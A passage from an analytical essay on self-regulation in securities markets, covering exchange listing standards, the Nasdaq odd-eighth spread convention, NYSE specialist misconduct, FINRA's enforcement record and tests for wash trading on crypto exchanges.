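The SEC's answer is fairly persuasive for new companies. An investor can refuse to buy shares with weak votes or pay less for them, whereas someone who already owns shares can lose votes after paying for them. The markets gave up a rule that buyers could partly replace by being careful, while keeping the protection that was harder to replace. So at most part of the difference between the 1926 policy and the 1994 rule should count as damage from a race to the bottom. The new rule would probably have allowed even General Motors' half-vote shares, because a listed company could still add a class with fewer votes than its existing stock. Still, the NYSE stopped enforcing its old policy at least partly because its competitors had weaker rules.

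### Looser standards at Amex, in Hong Kong and in London

Lower listing standards don't always attract companies. In 1992 Amex opened the Emerging Company Marketplace for small, growing companies that were not ready for its main list. Aggarwal and Angel (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Amex Emerging Company Marketplace*, found that for companies that joined, the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell their shares shrank dramatically, news coverage increased, and executives were satisfied. Yet few companies joined, and Amex closed the market in 1995.

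Aggarwal and Angel blame a series of scandals and the fact that most people with a stake in Amex had little to gain from the new market's success. In an earlier version, *The Rise and Fall of the AMEX Emerging Company Marketplace*, they add that auction markets like Amex have historically done worse than dealer markets for very small firms. The scandals show that admitting the wrong companies can hurt an exchange, so the companies listed there share some of the risk. But with three plausible causes and only one failed market, we can't tell how much the lower standards mattered.

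Hong Kong faced a problem more like the NYSE's. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, wanted a structure that let a group of its partners nominate most of the board. Hong Kong's exchange wouldn't accept it, so Alibaba listed in New York in 2014. In 2018 Hong Kong began to accept companies with unequal voting shares if they met certain conditions, including a minimum size and a limit of ten votes per share. Alibaba added a Hong Kong listing the following year.

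The American markets' agreement had kept American companies from switching exchanges to take votes from existing shareholders, but it did not stop a foreign company from going public in New York with a structure that Hong Kong prohibited. Coverage that looks complete within one country can therefore be poor for a company that can list anywhere. However, Hong Kong attached conditions when it relaxed its standard, and investors in a new listing could see how the company distributed power.

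A public regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, sets Britain's listing rules, but international competition still affected them. In 2021 the regulator allowed a limited form of dual-class shares on London's premium list and cut the minimum proportion of a company's shares in public hands from 25% to 10%. In 2024 it replaced the premium and standard lists with a single main category for commercial companies and stopped requiring shareholder votes on many large deals. The government wanted London to attract more listings, and it had given the regulator a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness. A public authority may be a less reliable backstop for self-regulation if it is also trying to win the same business.

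### Do strict rules attract better companies?

These episodes mostly involve companies that wanted weaker rules, but the law professor John Coffee argued in 1999 and 2002 that some companies want stricter ones. A company's controlling owners may struggle to convince outsiders that they won't take money from the business. Listing it in the United States makes them more believable because they accept American disclosure rules and the risk of enforcement. Coffee called this "bonding". If it works, investors should pay more for the company's shares.

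Huddart, Hughes and Brunnermeier reached a similar conclusion in a theoretical model published in 1999. Company insiders choose where to list and would prefer a market with little disclosure, because they profit from knowing more than other traders. But ordinary traders avoid such a market, and insiders need someone to trade with, so exchanges compete by raising their disclosure requirements.

The best-known evidence comes from *Why are foreign firms listed in the US worth more?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2004), which compared foreign companies that had also listed in the US with companies from the same countries that had not. At the end of 1997, the companies with a US listing had an average Tobin's q (roughly, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets) 16.5% higher than the others. For those on major American exchanges, the difference was 37%, even after the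 study controlled for several company and country characteristics.

This difference is large, but American rules may not have caused it. Companies choose whether to list in the US, and those with better prospects or more honest owners may be more likely to do so. Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues studied more than 4,000 companies from 31 countries in *Private Benefits of Control, Ownership, and the Cross-listing Decision* and found evidence of this kind of selection. Controlling owners were less likely to list their companies in the US when they gained more from their control in ways that other shareholders did not share.

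This finding supports part of Coffee's argument, since owners would have no reason to stay away if American rules had no effect. It also shows the limits of a race to the top. Strict rules attract the companies that find them easiest to follow, while the owners who most need restraining go elsewhere or stay at home. A strict exchange can therefore do very little about the worst conduct in the industry, even if its own members are excellent.

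In *Why are U.S. Firms Listed in Foreign Markets Worth More?*, Sarkissian and Schill test this explanation by looking at American companies that list abroad. If American rules create the extra value, these companies shouldn't gain much from a foreign listing. But Sarkissian and Schill find that the companies have a similar premium, and they find premiums for many other combinations of home and foreign markets. The size of these premiums has little to do with features unique to a particular country's institutions. Perhaps successful companies are more likely to list abroad, or a foreign listing brings them new investors and publicity.

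A change in the rules is a better test than a comparison between companies. After several accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed stricter requirements on companies listed on American exchanges. Foreign companies whose shares traded in the US only over the counter or in private placements were exempt. *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* compares matched pairs of companies from the two groups and finds that the cross-listing premium fell by about 10% for companies under the new law relative to the others. The paper notes that this result contrasts with 2007 work by Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz. If the paper is right, investors thought the stricter rules cost more than they were worth, at least for the average foreign company.

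I am cautious about calling this a race to the top. The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence that strict rules themselves make companies more valuable. The rules in Coffee's argument also come largely from federal law and are enforced by the SEC and private lawsuits. A premium for accepting those rules is weak evidence about whether an exchange would write and enforce equally strict ones on its own.

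### How strictly exchanges enforce their standards

Strict standards can only attract investors if the exchange enforces them. Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio (2008) examined enforcement by studying companies that American markets had removed. They counted more than 9,000 delistings since 1995, almost half of them involuntary. Of the 63 companies that the NYSE forced out in 2002, they followed 55 that moved to the Pink Sheets, a lightly regulated market with no listing standards.

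When these companies were delisted, their share prices fell by about half, volatility doubled, and the gap between buying and selling prices tripled as a percentage of the share price. Some of the fall in prices reflects the companies' own troubles, since 20 of the 55 were on the NYSE's list for bankruptcy. Even so, delisting is clearly a serious penalty for a company that, unlike General Motors in 1984, has no other major exchange willing to take it.

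The NYSE also applied its standards unevenly. It could remove a company whose average share price stayed below $1 for 30 trading days. Bethlehem Steel remained listed for 154 trading days after breaking this rule, but Mutual Risk Management remained for only one. Global Crossing lost its listing the day after it filed for bankruptcy, while Owens Corning kept its listing for more than two years after filing.

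Large companies that broke the price rule stayed listed for an average of 49 trading days, about as long as other companies that broke it, which doesn't support the suspicion that the exchange was protecting its largest customers. Macey and colleagues suggest that the NYSE was ambivalent about enforcing its standards in general. They also found that delistings for breaches of corporate governance rules were rare, and they think competition for listings may be part of the reason.

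They recommend giving failing companies a "soft landing" on a better alternative market, rather than simply delisting more of them. Delisting penalizes shareholders, who are often the people the standard was supposed to protect, and pushes them into a worse market. This is a good argument for companies that have merely become too small or whose share price has fallen too low. It is less convincing when a company's managers have deliberately broken a rule, because penalizing the managers would make more sense.

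### New exchanges and new rules in 2025 and 2026

Competition for listings has recently increased in the US. The NYSE moved its Chicago exchange to Dallas in 2025 and renamed it NYSE Texas. That September the SEC approved the Texas Stock Exchange, also based in Dallas. Companies now have more places to list, although a new exchange can compete on fees and service without weakening its rules. The 1994 agreement covered only the three markets that adopted it, and the SEC could only encourage others to follow. Whether a new exchange will be covered is therefore uncertain until it adopts a comparable rule.

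Some recent changes have loosened listing standards. In May 2026 the SEC approved an NYSE proposal to list a wider range of subscription rights, which let their holders buy a company's shares. The people who receive the rights no longer have to be existing shareholders (*Rights Offerings*, 2026). This gives companies more flexibility, but the change is technical and poor evidence of a race to the bottom.

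Nasdaq, by contrast, has moved to tighten its standards for very small companies, in response to concerns about price manipulation in thinly traded shares. In September 2025 it proposed that new companies qualifying on the basis of their income have at least $15 million in publicly held shares. Companies that operate mainly in China would have to raise at least $25 million when they went public. Nasdaq also wanted to remove companies faster if they had broken a listing standard and were worth less than $5 million.

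These proposals fit the argument that an exchange will protect its reputation, and they would cost Nasdaq some listing fees. But each of these companies brings Nasdaq little money, and a scandal at one could make investors suspicious of many others. Nasdaq had much less to lose by turning them away than the NYSE had in 1984, when enforcing its rule could have meant losing General Motors' listing.

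## How the US brokerage industry has policed its own members

Brokers can't switch regulators as easily as a listed company can switch exchanges. For decades nearly every firm that traded securities with the public belonged to the NASD, the NYSE or both, and since 2007 such firms have had to join FINRA. When General Motors threatened to leave the NYSE, the exchange lacked such broad coverage and leaving was easier. Yet the brokers' regulators still failed for years to stop profitable misconduct by some of their most powerful members.

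### Nasdaq's missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq, which the NASD both owned and regulated, customers traded with dealers called market makers. Each dealer posted a bid, at which it would buy a stock, and a higher ask, at which it would sell. Suppose one dealer bids $20 and asks $20 3/4, while another bids $20 1/2 and asks $21 1/4. A customer can sell at $20 1/2 and buy at $20 3/4. The gap between these two best prices is the inside spread.

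A customer who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $125 if the inside spread is 1/8 dollar and $250 if it is 1/4 dollar. Most of the extra $125 goes to the dealers.

Competition among dealers should keep the spread narrow. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks on the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange. The two groups were similar in share price and company size, according to Eisenbeiss (2002). If dealers chose their prices independently, prices ending in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 should have appeared regularly. In 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, they almost never did, so the inside spread was at least 25 cents.

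Christie and Schultz tested several innocent explanations, such as differences in trading activity or a habit of using rounder prices to speed up bargaining, but none explained the pattern. They then asked whether the dealers were colluding implicitly, though prices alone were not enough to answer the question.

Newspapers reported on May 26 and 27, 1994, that NASDAQ dealers were avoiding odd-eighth quotes. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that on May 27 dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd eighths, and the average spread in these stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, virtually all the dealers switched together. A sudden drop in dealing costs seems an unlikely explanation for the narrower spreads.

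Besides the publicity, the dealers faced pressure from NASD officials, who had met some of them on May 24 and urged them to narrow their spreads. Spreads narrowed much more slowly in most other stocks.

### How the dealers enforced their convention

The SEC and the Justice Department both investigated. The SEC's staff reviewed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' phone lines. According to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD and Nasdaq, dealers had a convention of quoting a stock only in even eighths if they kept at least 3/4 dollar between their own bids and asks. Quotes for more than 80% of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier followed the convention.

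A dealer who broke the convention might get angry phone calls, and other dealers might refuse to trade with the firm. One trader told the SEC that, as a junior, he had stopped narrowing spreads because he wanted to be accepted. The Justice Department found no sign that all the dealers had ever met and agreed to the convention.

The most convincing evidence came from Instinet, a private trading system where dealers could quote anonymously. The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally there for the same stocks, and about 85% of their Instinet quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. These quotes did not change the prices that dealers had to give the public, so nobody had much reason to object.

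A Nasdaq dealer who offered a better price often gained few customers, even though over 500 firms made markets there and a new dealer could enter easily. Other firms kept their own customers' orders and matched the best price on the screen, and some paid brokers to send them more orders. The narrower spread then reduced every dealer's earnings per trade. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior finance professors, doubted that dealers could sustain collusion in a market with so many firms and such easy entry.

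The repeated game in the second section helps explain why the convention lasted. A dealer who broke it earned little extra income, and the other dealers could see the breach immediately and retaliate. The convention therefore had timely detection and sufficient sanctions, but it cost customers money.

Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, disputes that the convention raised costs substantially. Michael Barclay had earlier examined 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the NYSE or the American Stock Exchange, and found that spreads fell more after the move for stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths. Benston extended the comparison to 1,044 stocks and attributed the difference to a few thinly traded stocks with spreads of at least $1.50. He also found no relevant change after May 1994, when the collusion had supposedly ended.

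Benston discloses that the NASD hired him in 1995 to review the original studies and that an academic journal rejected his paper. His objection about the thinly traded stocks is still serious enough to make the total overcharge uncertain. But he accepts that some dealers probably tried to fix prices, which was reason enough for the NASD to investigate.

### What the NASD did about it

The NASD had known about the convention for years. In June 1990 members of its trading committee described the practice as an "ethic" and said that dealers who narrowed spreads could expect phone calls. The committee was worried because the NYSE was using Nasdaq's wide spreads to lure companies away, but it left the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's top management a memo about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers. The memo recommended protecting dealers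 who competed on price, but the NASD still did not investigate. After the 1994 study, the NASD denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the finding.

The SEC blamed the market makers' influence within the NASD. Member firms always had a majority on its board. Committees of members decided whether the staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged the cases they approved. The NASD also saw wide spreads mainly as a threat to Nasdaq in its competition with the NYSE for listings, rather than as a possible violation by its members.

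It was similarly lenient about a rule that dealers must trade at the prices they post. It enforced this rule only after a written complaint, usually with a warning or a small fine. From 1991 to 1994, it brought six such cases against the larger firms that also belonged to the NYSE. It brought 13 in 1995, when it knew the SEC was concerned.

By contrast, the NASD pursued the small firms that made heavy use of its automatic system for small orders. Market makers disliked these firms because the system forced them to trade at their posted prices. The NASD set up a phone number for reporting violations on the system, and a New York committee made up largely of people from market-making firms held up applications from firms likely to use the system heavily. The SEC acknowledged that some of the small firms may well have broken rules. But anyone who only counted cases would have thought the NASD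 was actively enforcing its rules.

In its 1996 settlement with the SEC, the NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings and committed to spend $100 million over five years to improve enforcement and market surveillance. It had already put a non-industry majority on its board and separated its regulatory arm from the Nasdaq market. It now agreed to give its staff independence in disciplinary cases and to end the committees' power to block them. The SEC acknowledged that it too was responsible for overseeing the market.

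The SEC also changed the trading rules. From January 1997, dealers had to display customers' orders that improved on their own prices and to publish any better prices they offered on systems like Instinet. These rules made the convention harder to maintain even if the NASD never caught anyone. But old habits may have survived. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found evidence that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, as they would if they still feared retaliation.

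The largest payments came from private lawsuits. CBS News reported that 37 brokerages settled with investors while denying wrongdoing. The settlements totaled $1.027 billion for about 1.25 million claimants, according to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000). In a separate settlement, the Justice Department got the right to record traders' conversations at 24 firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement OKd in Case Against Brokers*. Investors' lawyers and antitrust officials, who had no role in self-regulation, therefore imposed many of the consequences.

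### The New York specialists

The NYSE had a similar failure a few years later. Trading in each of its stocks went through a specialist, a dealer on the exchange floor who was supposed to match customers' buy and sell orders. Specialists were allowed to trade for their own firms only when the market needed it, for example when a customer wanted to buy and no one else was selling.

If one customer is willing to sell at $20.00 and another to buy at $20.05, the specialist should match them directly. If he instead buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.05, his firm makes five cents a share on a trade the customers could have made without it. This is called interpositioning. In a related violation, trading ahead, the specialist fills one customer's order from the firm's own account and leaves the other customer to get a worse price.

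From 1999 to 2003, specialists at all seven of the NYSE's specialist firms did this repeatedly, costing customers more than $158 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) describes how the exchange missed most of it. The NYSE's surveillance program ignored orders until the specialist had been able to see them for 90 seconds, later reduced to 60. It also ignored cases where the spread was below 6.25 cents, and the exchange kept this limit for almost a year and a half after shares began trading in one-cent steps. For each specialist firm, analysts usually checked one random day a month and at most three alerts. The exchange's own internal auditors had warned since 1996 that these checks were inadequate.

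Even so, the program produced nearly 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002. The staff thought that about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were probably violations, but passed on only about 200 for investigation. Specialist firms said the trades were accidents, and investigators accepted this even though each trade took several extra keystrokes. Investigators also dropped small cases, including one that cost a customer $37, because they assumed nobody would knowingly break the rules for so little.

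During these four years the NYSE sent none of the cases to its enforcement division. It issued six letters of admonition and 24 fines totaling about $17,500, or about one dollar for every $9,000 that customers lost. One firm received a fine for 28 violations in 1996, a caution for 24 more in 1998 and a $1,000 fine for another 30 in 1999. A specialist firm could treat fines this small as a negligible business expense.

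The exchange deserves some credit for what followed. In June 2002 it discovered one specialist's interpositioning, then studied the whole floor and learned how common the practice was. In 2004 the SEC and the NYSE together made the seven firms give up the $158 million and pay $90 million in penalties.

In April 2005 the SEC censured the NYSE for failing to police the specialists and ordered it to comply with the law. The exchange had to set aside $20 million for outside audits, and partly for that reason the SEC did not seek a civil penalty. This was a mild response, because the NYSE had failed in a similar way before. In 1999 the SEC had ordered it to improve its surveillance of everyone on the floor, including specialists, after the exchange overlooked illegal trading by floor brokers.

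The SEC also brought cases against 20 former specialists. In a later decision on some of them, the SEC found that they had broken NYSE rules but cleared them of fraud. It also called for the NYSE to discipline those it had not yet disciplined.

The specialist firms were among the members who owned the NYSE at the time, so its leniency fits Reiffen and Robe's argument that broker-owned exchanges have weaker reasons to protect customers. The problem also existed outside New York. In May 2005 the SEC sanctioned the National Stock Exchange for failing to enforce some of its rules from 1997 through 2003, and the exchange's president paid $100,000 (SEC 2005).

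### FINRA since 2007

In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the NYSE that regulated member firms to form FINRA. Brokerage firms that had answered to both self-regulatory organizations now had one set of examiners and could no longer exploit differences between the two regulators.

Until 1983, a broker who traded outside the exchanges could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead of joining an industry association. Congress closed this option, and FINRA is now the only national association that a broker can join. But a firm can still leave the brokerage business and manage clients' savings as an investment adviser, in which case the SEC or a state supervises it. Jennifer Shaw, who directs a bar association for lawyers who represent investors, told a House subcommittee that more people in the industry move this way every year (Shaw 2026, *Testimony Jennifer L Shaw*). Leaving FINRA is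 therefore very difficult for a firm that needs to trade for customers, but less so for one that mainly gives advice.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. This is a large change from the NASD before 1996, but Shaw argues that some public governors are hard to tell from industry ones. Some had held industry seats, and others sat on the boards of companies that FINRA regulates. She also cites a 2012 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance and executive pay. The SEC checked whether the board had the right number of public members but did not examine their conflicts of interest.

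Most of FINRA's money comes from fees that depend on its members' revenue, staff and trading. It also keeps the fines it collects, though its policy is to spend them on board-approved projects and not to rely on them for running costs. The fees make FINRA dependent on the industry's prosperity, and keeping the fines gives brokers some reason to suspect its motives when it fines them.

### Madoff and Stanford

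FINRA faced its first major test almost immediately, when the owners of two of its member brokerage firms were accused of large frauds. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed to a fraud in which clients' statements showed about $65 billion that mostly did not exist. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud involving about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

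In 2009, a special committee of FINRA's board reviewed FINRA's examinations of the Madoff and Stanford firms. Madoff ran the fraud through his advisory business, which was outside FINRA's authority, but the committee concluded that examiners had come across facts that deserved more questions. The Stanford case was worse, because between 2003 and 2005 the NASD heard from at least five sources that the firm's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent. Its staff hesitated partly because it was unsure whether offshore certificates counted as securities.

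The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and that its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997. Having two regulators did not help when each had reason to think that part of the problem was someone else's responsibility. Self-regulation does not deserve all the blame for either fraud, because the SEC had clearer authority over Madoff's advisory business and also missed his fraud.

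### Advisers who keep their careers

Huge frauds are rare, so they are weak evidence of how well FINRA deals with ordinary misconduct. The best evidence is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), for which Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru collected the records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. The records come from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, which lists customer complaints, settlements, regulatory actions and dismissals.

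About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of these were repeat offenders. An adviser with a past offense was five times as likely to commit a new one as the average adviser. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found work at another firm in the industry within a year. These firms tended to pay less and to have more misconduct on their own records. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary savers and in counties with many elderly and less educated residents.

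Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't check records, while others attract more careful customers by keeping a clean record. An industry can therefore race to the top and to the bottom at the same time. FINRA supplied the information customers needed to avoid bad advisers, but many did not use it, and FINRA let most of these advisers keep working.

The study doesn't show whether FINRA reduces or increases misconduct, because there was no comparable group of American brokers without an SRO. It also counts settlements as misconduct, and a firm may settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more. These limitations less easily explain the high rate of repeat offenses. An adviser's record helped predict future misconduct, and employers could see that record when hiring.

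Since 2022, a FINRA rule has allowed it to label a firm with many past offenses a "restricted firm" and make it set aside money that it can't withdraw without permission, so that some money is left for customers who win claims. A firm that would qualify for the first time gets one chance to avoid the label by reducing its staff. Critics say FINRA has not used the label. If so, the rule gives high-risk firms little reason to change.

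### Fewer cases and small fines

FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015. These figures come from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, as reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Total fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but $26 million of that came from one case against Robinhood. The amount firms had to repay customers fell from $23 million to $15 million.

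A falling number of cases could mean that FINRA has become more lenient or that brokers are behaving better. Brian Rubin of Eversheds Sutherland mentions a strong stock market, a shrinking number of firms and FINRA's greater willingness to settle problems informally. All of these explanations are plausible, and we can't determine from the count how much each one matters.

Critics often say that the fines cost firms less than obeying the rules. Excluding the Robinhood case, the average fine in 2025 was a little under $120,000 per action. If a firm could save $200,000 a year by hiring too few supervisors and had a one-in-five chance of a $120,000 fine, its expected fine would be only $24,000. Fines are even smaller relative to the profits of large firms. Robinhood's parent company earned about $1.4 billion in 2024, so its fine equaled about a week of profit.

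In 2005, before FINRA existed, the NYSE fined Merrill Lynch $10 million, the second-largest fine the exchange had ever imposed. Merrill was earning almost $400 million a month at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For NYSE Unit, It's Get Tough or Get Out*.

Besides paying a fine, a firm may lose customers when a case becomes public, and a lifetime bar probably frightens an individual broker much more than a fine frightens a large bank. FINRA's sanctions are therefore likely to deter individuals and small firms more than a large firm whose policies cause the problem. FINRA could hardly expel one of the largest brokerages without disrupting the accounts of millions of customers.

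### Too close to the industry, or too hard on it?

In March 2026 a subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on FINRA and the equivalent body for municipal bonds. Shaw told the subcommittee that FINRA was increasingly serving the industry, especially the largest firms. Her main example was the private arbitration system that FINRA runs, which brokerage contracts usually require customers to use instead of going to court. Customers won less than 30% of the cases that reached a final hearing in 2025. In 2024 firms and brokers did not pay 37 cents of every dollar that arbitrators awarded to customers.

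The win rate is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because firms have good reason to settle the strongest claims before a hearing. The unpaid awards are harder to defend. Shaw also objected that FINRA had begun excluding arbitrators from consideration for a case because they had once ruled against the brokerage firm involved. This helps firms much more than customers, since most customers bring only one case. Her members earn their living from customers' claims and would lose from several of the changes FINRA was considering. She still preferred FINRA's arbitration to the private alternatives, which she considered more expensive and more secretive.

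Many brokers and conservatives make the opposite complaint, that FINRA is too harsh and answers to nobody. Project 2025, a policy program from the Heritage Foundation and its allies, proposed abolishing FINRA and moving its work to the SEC. Hester Peirce, before she became an SEC commissioner, argued that FINRA escapes the controls that hold government regulators accountable to Congress, the president and the public. Shaw quoted this criticism with approval. Critics on both sides agree that outsiders have trouble controlling FINRA.

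FINRA responded to the industry's complaints by asking two outsiders, the law professor Paul Eckert and the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes, to review its enforcement program. Their review, published in June (FINRA, 2026), makes 24 recommendations. Under these, FINRA would tell a firm in writing when its case goes to the enforcement department, publish a manual of its procedures, and explain its evidence before bringing charges. A neutral official could hear objections to demands for information. FINRA would also set time limits for bringing cases, with five years as a possible starting point where federal law sets no guide.

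Other proposals would move cases away from formal discipline. FINRA would resolve more technical violations informally and give firms more credit for cooperating. It would also expand its program for minor violations and raise the program's maximum fine from the current $2,500.

There is a good case for many of these protections, because nearly all disciplinary cases against firms end in a settlement, and the right to appeal does little for a firm that can't wait for the result. But almost every recommendation protects the firm under investigation, and few would help FINRA catch more misconduct or compensate more customers. Eckert and Paredes say they did not set out to recommend more or less enforcement. They relied on meetings and their own judgment rather than data on past cases, so we can't judge from the review whether FINRA is too harsh.

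Eckert and Paredes recommend that FINRA's chief executive take part in discussions of individual cases before FINRA resolves them. This could make decisions more consistent, but it would also give firms a reason to lobby the chief executive. In 1996, after the Nasdaq scandal, the SEC insisted on independence for the staff to protect cases from that kind of influence.

### Alpine's challenge

The most serious legal challenge came from Alpine Securities, a small Utah firm. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the firm expelled for mistreating customers, including by charging a $5,000 monthly account fee, and told it to stop the misconduct. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, the enforcement staff alleged more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop and sought to expel the firm through a faster procedure. Alpine sued, arguing that a private company could not constitutionally hold such power.

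In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. But the court let the fast-track hearing continue and did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole was constitutional. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding as well. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

The ruling doesn't affect most of FINRA's work, since FINRA rarely expels firms through the fast track. But it does slow expulsion, FINRA's most severe penalty, in urgent cases. If a firm is stealing from its customers, FINRA may now have to rely on narrower orders or on the SEC while the expulsion is under review.

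### What FINRA adds, and what the SEC adds

FINRA has powers that a voluntary association lacks, because the law makes membership compulsory. It can demand documents and testimony from any member, and bar people who refuse. It can inspect firms that wouldn't have chosen to join. Its database can track brokers from one employer to the next because they can't opt out of being listed. If the largest brokerages could resign, FINRA would probably have to bargain with them over each expensive rule.

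FINRA also provides many more inspectors than the SEC has been able to pay for. Richard Ketchum, then FINRA's chief executive, told Congress in 2012 that the SEC had examined about 8% of investment advisers in the previous year, while the SEC and FINRA together had examined more than half of all brokerage firms. Ketchum was arguing for an SRO for advisers as well, and inspections can miss serious fraud, as they did with Madoff. But the large difference suggests that industry funding pays for a lot of routine supervision.

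FINRA and its predecessors deserve less credit for confronting powerful members on their own initiative. The NASD brought more cases against large dealers once the SEC was investigating, and it ended its members' control of the board only after the scandal. The NYSE did uncover the specialists' interpositioning itself, but three years after the SEC had ordered it to improve its surveillance. In both cases the SEC had the legal power to act much earlier. It opened its Nasdaq inquiry four years after the NASD's committee discussed the convention, and only after two professors published their findings.

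The SEC's contribution is therefore substantial but unreliable. InvestmentNews has reported a 71% drop in the SEC's actions against public companies in the 2026 fiscal year. That figure doesn't cover brokers, and FINRA's own caseload had already been falling for a decade. But if the SEC also becomes less willing to pursue brokers, the model by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty predicts that FINRA will become less active too, because its members will have less reason to support strict enforcement.

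## Crypto trading platforms

American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, but most crypto trading platforms developed without a similar requirement. A founder could set one up in a lightly regulated country, accept customers from almost anywhere and decide which rules to follow. As late as 2022, exchanges that had accepted New York's strict licence handled less than 3% of ordinary crypto trading. A platform could therefore refuse regulation and still compete for nearly all the business.

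### One company, three jobs

In the stock market, an exchange runs the trading, a broker takes the customer's order, and a custodian holds the customer's shares and cash. A large crypto platform usually does all three. Customers send it dollars or bitcoins, which it records as balances in its own database. When two customers trade, the platform just changes their balances. Nothing appears on the blockchain, the public ledger of a cryptocurrency, until somebody moves coins in or out of the platform. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a trade was real or whether the platform still has the coins it owes.

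This gives a dishonest platform several ways to make money. It can fake its trading volume to look popular, usually through wash trading. In a wash trade the same person is both buyer and seller, so coins seem to change hands but nobody takes any risk. The platform can also list poor tokens. Issuers will pay a lot for a listing because it gives them access to buyers, and the platform collects trading fees even if the token later becomes worthless. In 2023 a Seoul court jailed two former employees of Coinone, a Korean exchange, for taking bribes to list tokens.

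The most dangerous temptation for a platform is to use customers' deposits, for example by lending them to an affiliated trading firm. This can go on for years if prices are rising and few customers withdraw their money.

### Three tests for fake trades

The best evidence on fake volume comes from Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*. They collected about 448 million transactions in four major cryptocurrencies from 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. The study classifies three of the exchanges, Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini, as regulated because they had a licence from New York's financial regulator. It divides the other 26 by web traffic into ten larger exchanges, including Binance, and 16 smaller ones.

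One test uses the first digit of each trade's size. In many natural sets of numbers, the digit N comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/N), a pattern known as Benford's law, so about 30.1% start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. The pattern appears when amounts grow or shrink by percentages. An order of 10 coins has to double before it starts with 2, but an order of 90 coins needs to grow by only 11% to start with 1. On Coinbase, 32.75% of bitcoin trades started with 1, which is close to the prediction. All three regulated exchanges passed the test, but two of the ten larger unregulated exchanges and half of the smaller ones failed it for at least one currency.

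Another test uses people's preference for round numbers. On Bitstamp, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin, while the most common unrounded size in that range made up 2.5%. A program that generates fake trades of random sizes wouldn't produce such a peak. All the regulated exchanges had clear peaks at round sizes, but half of the smaller unregulated ones had none in any of the currencies.

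The last test concerns very large trades. In ordinary markets, the share of trades larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, with α between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, trades above 10 bitcoins should be about 2.8 times as common as trades above 20. The regulated exchanges fitted this pattern, while ten of the 16 smaller unregulated exchanges had an α outside the usual range for all four currencies.

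The tests are useful together because a program that passes one may fail another, but they are not equally reliable. In *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, Aloosh and Li (2024) checked them against internal records that hackers had leaked from Mt. Gox, a major exchange. The records showed individual traders filling their own orders. Aloosh and Li found the tests based on first digits and round sizes useful, but the one based on large trades pointed to the opposite conclusion. Cong and colleagues reply that early fakers on Mt. Gox made many small trades, which would leave the largest ones looking normal. I would still give the large-trade test less weight.

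### How much of the volume was fake

Cong and colleagues also used round numbers to estimate how much volume was fake. On the regulated exchanges, about 30% of trades had round sizes. The researchers calculated how much unrounded volume normally goes with a given round volume on these exchanges, and treated any excess elsewhere as fake. For example, an exchange might report $30 million of round trades and $270 million of unrounded ones. If $30 million of round trades normally goes with $70 million of unrounded ones, they would count the other $200 million as fake, which is two-thirds of the reported volume.

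By this method, 77.5% of the total volume the unregulated exchanges reported was fake. An earlier draft, *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021), also gives a much lower estimate based on Benford's law.

| Exchanges | Number | Share of tests failed | Fake volume, from round sizes | Fake volume, from first digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated | 3 | 0% | under 5% | 3.1% |
| Larger unregulated | 10 | 20.6% | 53.4% | 12.9% |
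| Smaller unregulated | 16 | 61.8% | 81.7% | 18.5% |

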